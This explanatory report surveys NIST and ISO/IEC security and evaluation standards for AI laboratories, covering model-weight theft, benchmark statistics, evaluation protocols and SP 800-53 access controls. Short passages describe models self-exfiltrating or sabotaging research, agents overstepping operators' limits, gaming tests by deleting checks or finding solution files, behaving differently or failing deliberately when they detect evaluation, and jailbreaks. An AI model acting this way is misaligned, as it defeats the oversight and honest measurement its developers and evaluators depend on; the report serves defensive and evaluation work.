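# Security and Evaluation Standards for AI Laboratories: the NIST and ISO Frameworks and Their Gaps

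## What AI laboratories protect, who tests them and what a standard is

Security and evaluation standards for AI laboratories set out how a company building advanced AI models should protect them, and how the company or somebody else should test them. Most of the security standards in use began as rules for ordinary information systems. Their main publishers are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and two international bodies that publish jointly, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). NIST and some private groups are now adapting these standards for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Much of this work was still in draft in October 2026.

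Frontier developers make claims that outsiders cannot easily check. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of its own safety rules. It reported more than 100 security controls (required technical or organisational safeguards) against theft of the model, mainly by sophisticated non-state attackers, and said it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required them. Both statements may well be accurate, but Anthropic wrote the rules, chose the controls and judged the test results. A reader of the announcement cannot tell whether the controls work or whether another tester would have judged the model the same way. Checking such claims requires a criterion that the company did not write for itself and a person with enough access to apply it.

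### Model weights and their copies

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training on a vast quantity of text and other data until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else in the laboratory. They condense all the data, computing power and research that went into training. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only suitable computers and knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

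A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Some developers publish their models' weights. Once the weights of these "open-weight" models are public, there is no reason to guard any particular copy.

A large model's weights are harder to steal because they take longer to transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out takes just under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic's 2025 controls included preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, which the company expected to tighten until it would be very hard for a thief to finish copying the weights before being detected.

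Several copies of a model's weights exist at once. The cluster of processors that trains the model holds the weights as they change, along with checkpoints, the saved versions that engineers return to after a fault. Once the model is on sale, machines in one or more data centres load copies to answer customers. Researchers also need access for fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, and for interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside the model do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would confine all of this work to isolated enclaves that run only approved code. Serving copies are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach them over the internet at any hour, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built facilities to address this. RAND pointed out in 2024 that an attacker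 can still steal the weights from a less secure copy, however good the defences are elsewhere.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have access to a model's weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Separating permission to use a model from permission to read its weights resolves part of the dispute. Most work needs only the model's outputs, so a developer can let many people query the weights through an interface that makes them hard to copy.

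A developer that rents its machines from a cloud company depends on that company's technicians, who can physically reach the hardware that holds the weights. Contractors and outside evaluators, who test a model without being employees of its developer, also need access to it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuth, describes a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, on the risks of such access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, gives an example from April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The account is second-hand, and using a model is not the same as copying its weights, but a supplier's login was apparently enough to get past Anthropic's limits on who could use the model.

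The newest users inside a laboratory are AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent that runs experiments or edits code needs permissions, much as an employee does. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft contains no safeguards specific to it.

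### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists protect three separate properties, and a claim that a model is "secure" may concern only one of them. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can obtain the information. A competitor's spy who copies the model's weights breaches confidentiality, even if the original stays in place.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without permission. An attacker could breach it by planting documents in the training data that make the model write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears. Nothing would have left the laboratory, but the model would not be the one its developer meant to build. Integrity also matters for testing, because an evaluation is evidence about a product only if the tested model and the product are the same.

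Availability means the system works when its users need it. If an attack shuts down the servers that run a model hospital staff rely on, availability is lost, even though the weights remain secret and intact.

These properties can conflict. At the highest of RAND's five security levels, staff are barred from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in the live service, so the company accepts a longer outage to reduce the risk of theft. RAND's 2024 study addressed only confidentiality, specifically the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect all three properties, and they extend the protection to research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. Two companies that both say they follow "the RAND levels" could therefore mean quite different amounts of protection.

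### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The simplest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks make it easy to repeat a test and compare models. They lose their value if the questions appear in the training data, because a high score may then reflect memorised answers. One remedy is to keep the test material away from developers, and NIST has launched a programme that gives researchers a sequestered testbed for evaluation.

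In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's 2025 announcement describes one target, a "universal jailbreak", which is a systematic method of getting past a model's safeguards and extracting long chains of information useful for building weapons. The company offered rewards to outsiders who could find one. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because a more skilled or more patient team might have succeeded. A red-teaming report is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the number of testers, their skills and the time they had.

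An agent task gives the model a goal, a set of tools and an environment to work in. The tester might put the model on a simulated company network with a planted flaw and record whether it retrieves a hidden file. Such a test is closer to real use than a questionnaire, but it is expensive to build and needs containment because the model is taking actions. In October 2026, US agencies published guidance on agents that overstep their operators' limits during training and evaluation.

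These methods require different levels of access. Anyone with an ordinary account can run many benchmarks, but a tester assessing what a criminal could do with a model may need a version with its safeguards switched off. The laboratory has to protect that version too, so more thorough testing can increase security risk.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Governments and private evaluators do some too, usually on terms the developer has agreed to. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download and test them. NIST says its testing centre evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. If a model's weights are secret, an outsider who wants more access than an ordinary customer has to ask the company whose claims are being tested.

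### Laws, standards, guidelines and certificates

A law binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can penalise a breach. A US executive order has a narrower reach. The president uses it to instruct federal agencies, and it can impose duties on private companies only where the president already has legal authority to do so. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as directing agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security.

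A standard, strictly defined, is a document that sets rules for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Following it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. In ISO/IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so an inspector can find an organisation in breach only of a "shall".

A guideline consists of recommendations. For example, ExecutiveGov reported that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had issued ten voluntary practices in their October 2026 guidance on agents. A developer can ignore all ten without breaking a rule, though doing so may be unwise.

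A document's title is a poor guide to its status. The *SL5 Standard* is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from a non-profit task force, although security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. "Framework" is used even more loosely. NIST uses it for its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes that any organisation may adopt. AI developers use it for their own policies, in which, as RAND describes them, a company matches a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that it commits to meet. Anthropic's stricter tier for Claude Opus 4 came from one of these policies. A company can rewrite such a policy, even if it is demanding and sincerely meant.

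Unlike these documents, a certificate is a statement about a particular organisation. An independent certification body inspects the organisation and declares that it meets a named standard, and an accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. The declaration holds for a limited period and covers a stated part of the organisation's work, so a certificate for a company's customer-facing software does not show that its training cluster meets the standard. An organisation can be certified only against a standard that sets requirements, although companies sometimes advertise that they are "aligned" with a document that only makes suggestions.

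### NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. It develops measurement methods and publishes technical guidance, most of it free. This guidance is voluntary for private companies, but much of it is compulsory for federal agencies. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the rules that implement it require agencies to choose safeguards for their information systems from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. This requirement also covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, but not national security systems, which follow separate rules. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and sell it to private customers without applying any NIST controls, but may need to apply several hundred of them to serve a government customer.

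NIST tests AI models through its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards. Its other duties are to guard American technology against what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation and to help secure US dominance of international standards. CAISSI is independent of any one developer, but these duties give it a declared interest in the success of the industry whose models it tests.

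The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) told its advisers. The later change to CAISSI is part of a wider renaming. *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", for the same technologies. Older documents keep their titles, so both terms are in use. The project that adapts SP 800-53 to AI was known as COSAiS until October 20, 2026, and now appears as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

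ISO and the IEC are non-governmental organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. Experts nominated by those members draft a standard in committee, and the members then vote on it, often through several rounds. This process gives a standard recognition in many countries at once, but it usually takes years, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. ISO and the IEC do not certify anyone themselves. Separate certification bodies do so for standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. ISO and the IEC fund part of their work by selling the documents, so an outsider who wants to compare a company's certificate with the requirements behind it generally has to buy the text, whereas anyone can download the NIST catalogue for free.

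## Standards for running and reporting AI evaluations

An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for testing a model. It sets out what the test measures, which questions or tasks the model receives and in what form, and how the tester scores, analyses and reports the results. Two testers can give the same questions to the same model and report different scores because they followed different protocols.

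Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. A model always answers 140 of them correctly, answers another 40 correctly half the time, and never answers the remaining 20 correctly. With one attempt per question, it scores 80% on average. If the tester allows five attempts at each question and counts any success, the score is about 89%. If all five attempts must be correct, it is about 71%. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who does not know the scoring rule cannot compare them with another model's score.

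### NIST's draft AI 800-2

NIST's main guidance on such choices is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. Its testing centre, then called CAISI, released an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. The draft contains nine voluntary practices in three stages, mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. It covers only benchmarks that software can score without a person marking each answer. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, states that such tests cannot meet every objective but are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

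The first stage is choosing a benchmark. The evaluator should write down the purpose of the measurement and the capability it should capture. Average performance may be enough for a company buying a chatbot, while someone assessing a serious risk may need to know the model's best or worst behaviour. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the evaluator should also record whether each candidate benchmark measures that capability directly or only measures a proxy. A multiple-choice virology test, for instance, measures knowledge directly but is only a proxy for the ability to help somebody in a laboratory. The evaluator also has to consider whether the questions were in the model's training data. *Agents IA* (DCOD, 2026), a post on a French-language security blog, describes one aid from the NIST draft, the "canary string". This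 is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in their files so that a tester can later check whether a model was trained on them.

The second stage covers designing the protocol, writing the code, running the test and debugging it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four design principles as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes scores easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another and understate its abilities. External validity, the resemblance between the test and real use, may require long and expensive tasks.

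An AI agent can often raise its score by working for longer, so the evaluator should set a budget. DCOD gives the example of 500,000 tokens, weighted for input and output. Internet access is another decision that NIST treats as especially consequential, according to Smith, because a connected model may look up the answers. (Keeping an agent inside its test environment is a separate problem.)

In the third stage, the evaluator analyses and reports the results. NIST asks for a standard error or confidence interval with each score, since a model's answers differ from run to run and the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the possible ones. It also warns that these figures may not capture the effects of prompt wording or the test environment. Evaluators should share the details of the protocol and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. The draft describes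 the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Claims should stay within what the test measured. For example, a score of 80% on a set of virology questions does not by itself show that a model could do a virologist's job.

The comment period for the initial draft of AI 800-2 closed on March 31, 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by late November. Other AI institutes were still citing the initial draft in July. On November 24 the centre, by then called CAISSI, issued another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. It covers how to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without it. Its number, SP 2400-801, is from a different series, so a final AI 800-2 might also appear under a new number.

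### Objections to the draft

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, and it does not appear to have replied to them publicly. Several respondents published their own comments.

The researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability. A model that answered each of the 200 questions above correctly four times in five would score 80%, the same as the model in the example. But it would get only about a third of the questions right five times in a row, against 71% for the example model. An operator could also find the 20 questions that the example model always fails and pass them to a person. This wouldn't work for the other model, because its failures would fall on different questions each time.

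The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured consistency between runs, robustness to reworded instructions and technical faults, the models' ability to predict their own failures, and the severity of those failures. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers say these findings are preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys in a customer-service benchmark had made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

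The Princeton team asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is reasonable for estimating average accuracy but a poor fit for an agent that will act unsupervised, because one run per task cannot show whether a success was luck. The Princeton team used five runs, so adopting its practice would multiply the cost of a single-run evaluation by five.

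In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons, a small organisation that works on standards for AI behaviour, points out that the draft does not cover using test results to decide whether a system receives a credential. A certifier would need a pass mark, an evaluator independent of the applicant, a record of who had handled the test material, and rules on when an updated model must be tested again. These omissions matter if insurers or regulators start to rely on the document, but NIST wrote it as voluntary advice, and its nine practices do not set a pass mark.

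Civil-rights groups criticised the choice of what to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had tried the draft by testing whether language models steer homebuyers by race when they recommend houses. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, because an evaluator can follow every later practice and still miss discrimination that the benchmark was not designed to detect. By reading the raw data, its staff also found errors that the automatic scoring had missed.

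The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice to test for two kinds of discrimination: different treatment of people who differ only in a protected characteristic, and unequal outcomes between demographic groups. They also want NIST to support new benchmarks for these fields. In several of their requests, they ask NIST to "require" something, which it cannot do through a voluntary guideline. Adding discrimination to the draft's examples of worst-case behaviour would be a much smaller change.

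### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates two quantities that a single score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the benchmark could have included.

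The 200-question example shows how much the distinction matters. A standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the tester repeated the measurement. For the model's 80%, it takes four different values:

| | These 200 questions | All questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Average of ten runs | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |

Only the 40 uncertain questions out of the 200 make the score vary from run to run. Each behaves like a coin toss, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the 40 together have a variance of 10. The standard error of the score is therefore √10 ÷ 200, or 1.6 percentage points. Averaging ten runs divides the standard error by √10, reducing it to 0.5 percentage points.

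For the wider population, a repeated measurement would use 200 new questions, which might be easier or harder. With one run, each question is scored right or wrong, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the standard error is √(0.16 ÷ 200), or 2.8 points. Differences between questions account for 0.11 of the variance, and the model's inconsistency on the same question accounts for 0.05. Ten runs reduce the second part to 0.005 but leave the first unchanged, so the standard error falls only to √(0.115 ÷ 200), or 2.4 points. Even unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.3 points. To halve the error, the tester needs about four times as many questions.

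A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. After ten runs, the tester could put the model between 79% and 81% on this benchmark, but only between about 75% and 85% on questions of this kind. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The summary also says that many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which is valid for generalized accuracy but gives too large a figure for benchmark accuracy. In the example, this method gives 2.8 points after one run.

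Keller and colleagues also propose using the generalized linear mixed model, which is widely used in other sciences. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The statistician treats the difficulties as draws from one distribution and estimates them together with the abilities, using every AI model's answers to every question. Because each AI model's results help show how hard the questions are, the method can often give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

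The team applied it to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models did well on some questions and badly on others, and tended to get the same result when a question was repeated. On the fallacy task, their scores varied less between questions, but they were less consistent when a question was repeated.

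The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across questions. If the questions fall into three separate clumps, as in the 200-question example, the usual bell curve would describe them badly. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the data. But any claim about generalized accuracy also depends on the benchmark's questions being typical, which no statistical method can establish.

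### The international network's guidance

Government AI institutes have begun to agree on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on AI 800-2 and is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

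Its most specific advice concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators may rewrite prompts or change settings many times before a model performs well. If they tune and score on the same questions, the score will be too high because they have fitted the protocol to those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the benchmark into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test.

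The split leaves a small benchmark with too few questions for a precise final score. If the tester of the 200-question benchmark keeps 50 questions for the final score, the standard error for the wider population rises from 2.8 points to 5.7 with one run. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A tester with several thousand questions can tune on a small fraction of them.

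The network also asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company serving it, the settings and whether its safeguards were on. If another AI model marks the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. They should also read transcripts, since a model may score well by finding a solution file left in the test environment or deleting a check that its code would fail.

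The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. It excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, assessments that need a domain expert, and tests of propensity, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It refers readers elsewhere for most difficulties in testing agents. It also does not cover how to build a new evaluation, how to interpret the results, or which practices a tester with little money should put first. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the members will give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

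### Keeping the questions secret

A tester can follow all this advice and still get a misleading score if the model was exposed to the questions before the test. NIST's sequestered testbed, launched in July 2026 as Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), addresses this problem. According to NIST (2026), it provides common data, metrics and scoring.

Researchers can contribute data and tasks, and NIST will run leading models on them. Developers can submit models to see how they compare with others on the same tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that participation is voluntary and that the programme will expand in four phases. It starts by testing models that interpret images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST cautions that results from so few tasks do not predict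 general performance and that publishing a score is not government approval. The first three subjects do not cover the cyber or weapons capabilities that CAISI evaluates.

CAISSI has also worked on a secret test closer to those concerns. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. Even when the models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. If each answer is scored simply as right or wrong, the best score from one run has a standard error of about 1.9 points as an estimate of accuracy on all such questions.

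Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to check. They can't look for ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key, or repeat the test, as they could with a public benchmark, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO and the IEC are developing their own series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, appeared in 2025 as a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not settled enough for a full international standard. Other parts, including ones on red-teaming and on verification and validation, were in preparation at the end of 2025 and may have advanced since. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use.

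NIST hopes to influence this work, and in 2025 it published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop. It intends the document to be a general framework that fits with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft NIST released in August 2026, describes a method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own aims. Comments are due by October 6. All of this work concerns how to design a test, while an older standard covers whether a particular tester is competent to carry one out.

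### Could a model evaluation meet ISO/IEC 17025?

ISO/IEC 17025 sets competence requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, can apply to an accreditation body, which examines its staff, equipment and methods before accrediting it for particular tests. The standard covers laboratories of every kind and does not mention language models, but four of its main requirements are relevant to testing them.

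The laboratory must use validated methods, meaning methods backed by evidence that they suit their intended purpose. Its measurements must be traceable through a documented chain of calibrations to an accepted reference. For instance, a balance may be checked against weights that another laboratory has compared with a national standard. The laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its results, accounting for every significant source of error. Its reports must identify the item tested and state that the results apply only to that item.

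AI 800-3 covers part of the uncertainty requirement. In the 200-question example, the standard error of 2.4 points after ten runs accounts for the choice of questions and the model's inconsistency, but not for prompt wording. If scores varied across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard error would be about 3.1 points. An accredited laboratory would have to measure the effect of prompt wording and include it in the reported uncertainty.

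Traceability is harder because there is no unit of ability in virology. In such cases, ISO/IEC 17025 accepts a reference material or a clearly described, agreed method instead. Evaluators could use an open-weight model as their reference material. Several laboratories would first establish its score on a fixed version of the benchmark, and each would then rerun it before testing a new model to check that its own equipment was working. NAAIMES recommends a similar but weaker check, comparing early results with the developer's published scores, which may themselves be wrong. An AI model that marks the answers is also part of the measuring equipment, and the NFHA letter warns that an evaluation can break down when a provider withdraws such a model.

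Changes to a model after testing are manageable, because a result would apply only to the version tested. It is harder to identify that version. A company may serve a compressed model or alter its configuration, and a tester with only remote access may not notice. A tester with access to the weights could compute a digital fingerprint and include it in the report, but one without access has to accept the developer's label. As The Box Commons argued, somebody must also decide how large an update can be before the old result lapses.

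An evaluation method is less valid if the model has already seen the questions. Using new, secret questions largely solves this problem, but the testing laboratory has to show that each new set is about as hard as the last. The laboratory also needs an assurance that the developer will not keep the questions, because testing a model on the developer's servers means sending the developer the whole test.

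The most serious obstacle is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. Some models mention their suspicion in the transcript, but others may suspect a test without saying so, and how to measure this is still an open research question. To predict a model's behavior in ordinary use from its test results, a laboratory would have to show that the model behaves the same way in both settings, and there is no accepted method for doing so. Claims about what a model can do are less affected, because a success proves the capability whether or not the model knew it was being tested, although a failure could be deliberate.

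A laboratory could make a plausible case to be accredited for a narrow test that measures how an identified version of a model scores on unseen questions, under a fixed protocol and with a stated uncertainty. It could not yet make that case for a finding that a model will behave safely in use.

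## Access control in the NIST catalogue, applied to model weights

A model's secrecy and the value of its test results both depend on who can access its weights. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may use a resource, and how.

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model's weights out of a laboratory's store. Her username identifies her by stating who she claims to be, and her PIN and hardware key authenticate her by giving evidence for that claim. The system then checks whether she has permission to copy the weights, which is authorization. Information-flow control separately restricts where the weights may go, whoever is asking. Even if the engineer has permission to copy them, the system should refuse if the destination is her laptop. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes such a rule, which keeps weights on secure servers and off local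 devices.

### How the catalogue works

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), now in its fifth revision (2020), sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and AU for audit and accountability. AC-3 is the third control in the access control family. The numbers reflect the order in which NIST added the controls, not their importance.

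Many controls have enhancements, which add a function or make the control stronger. AC-3(2), for example, adds dual authorization to AC-3. An organisation that selects an enhancement must also apply the control it belongs to. Each entry includes a discussion with explanations and examples, but only the control text sets requirements.

Much of the control text in SP 800-53 has blanks for the organisation to fill in. Some blanks accept any value, while others offer a list of options. The chosen value becomes part of the control, and an assessor checks the organisation against it. AC-2, for example, requires an organisation to review its accounts at a frequency it chooses, so a laboratory that reviews them every month and one that reviews them every two years could both meet the control. An outsider who hears that a laboratory "implements SP 800-53" learns little without seeing the values.

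The catalogue contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements, and no organisation needs them all. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets out three baseline sets of controls: low, moderate and high. Federal agencies choose between them by rating the harm that would follow a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Limited harm is rated low, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. If a laboratory rated its weight store high for confidentiality and integrity but moderate for availability, it would start from the high baseline, which has about 370 controls and enhancements. A private developer that uses this method rates the harm itself, and might settle on moderate if it counted only its own commercial losses.

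An organisation starts from a baseline and can add or remove controls to suit its risks. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a whole class of systems, and NIST is writing several for AI. Separation of duties is in the moderate and high baselines, according to *Separation of Duties* on STIG Viewer, a site that republishes the catalogue. Neither dual authorization for privileged commands nor the enhancement on preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system) is in any of the three baselines. A laboratory could therefore apply the whole high baseline and still let one administrator release a model's weights.

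NIST lets a laboratory that rents its machines inherit some controls from another organisation. A cloud company, for example, might supply the guards and locked doors while the laboratory manages the accounts. NIST warns that a shared control can become a single point of failure, and that dividing a control between two parties adds risk if their responsibilities are unclear.

As of April 2026, the latest release of the catalogue was 5.2.0, which NIST issued on August 27, 2025. It added one control and two enhancements, all outside the access control family, and did not change the text of the access controls.

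### Accounts and permissions

Account management (AC-2) covers an account from its creation to its removal. The laboratory must define which types of account it allows, name the people who approve new ones, and monitor their use. It must also set deadlines for telling account managers that somebody has left, changed jobs or no longer needs access. For a weight store, an hour might be a reasonable deadline when somebody leaves. The laboratory has to decide whether to allow shared accounts, which make it harder to establish who did what. One enhancement requires it to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk within a set time of discovering the risk, so it has to decide in advance how much evidence justifies disabling an account.

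Authentication has its own family of controls. Enhancements to IA-2 require at least two kinds of proof at login, such as a PIN and a physical key. A stricter enhancement requires one of the proofs to come from a separate device, which makes it harder for an attacker who controls an engineer's computer to impersonate her.

Access enforcement (AC-3) requires the system to apply the permissions the organisation has approved. The laboratory first has to decide which actions need separate permissions. It should separate using a model from accessing its weights, and it might also require different permissions for loading, copying, changing and deleting the weights, since each action carries different risks.

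The laboratory must also decide what people may do with access once they have it. Under discretionary access control, an engineer who can read a file may pass it on or give others access to it. Under mandatory access control, the system prevents both, and she cannot change the rules. Mandatory control suits weights better, but it applies only inside the system, so the laboratory needs other means to protect any copy that leaves.

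Least privilege (AC-6) limits every user, and every program acting for a user, to the access its task needs. The laboratory has to decide what each task needs and how often to review permissions, because people tend to keep those from old projects. NIST's enhancements also require administrators to use an ordinary account for ordinary work, and prohibit privileged access for people outside the organisation. But NIST counts contractors and guest researchers as insiders if the organisation gives them a status equivalent to that of employees, so the laboratory's policy determines whether an outside evaluator can have privileged access.

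Another enhancement, AC-6(8), prevents software that the laboratory lists from running with more privileges than the person using it. A model's query interface needs more privileges than its users, because it reads weights that they are not allowed to read. The laboratory would have to leave the interface off the list and ensure that users cannot make it reveal the weights.

Separation of duties (AC-5) divides a sensitive process among several people. In NIST's example, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. Otherwise one person could grant herself access to the weights, copy them and delete the evidence. The laboratory has to identify which duties to separate, and this may be difficult in a small company where two or three engineers run everything.

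### Dual authorization

Dual authorization requires two people to approve the same action, whereas separation of duties gives different people different jobs. AC-3(2) leaves the organisation to list the actions that need dual authorization. For a weight store, these might include copying weights to a new location, exporting encryption keys and changing the approval rule itself. A thief can use a command that the list omits, but if the list is too long, approvers see dozens of requests a day and may stop reading them. Thiergart and colleagues' draft for the highest security level also leaves the list to each laboratory, but it requires someone from the most closely vetted group to take part in every operation on weights.

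A hypothetical example shows how much the rule could help. Suppose that any one of 50 people can release the weights, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding to steal them. Assume that these decisions are independent.

The chance that nobody turns in a year is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.12%, so the risk of theft is about 4.9%. With dual authorization, a theft needs at least two people who have turned. The chance that exactly one person turns is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹, or 4.76%. Subtracting both figures from 100% leaves a risk of 0.12%. The same calculation for 10 people gives the second row:

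| People who can release the weights | One person is enough | Two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

If one person's approval is enough, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of people who can approve. If two must approve, it is roughly proportional to the number of possible pairs, which is 1,225 among 50 people but only 45 among 10. Reducing the group from 50 to 10 cuts the risk by a factor of about 5 without dual authorization and about 27 with it, so in this example the two measures work much better together than either does alone. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit access to the low tens of people.

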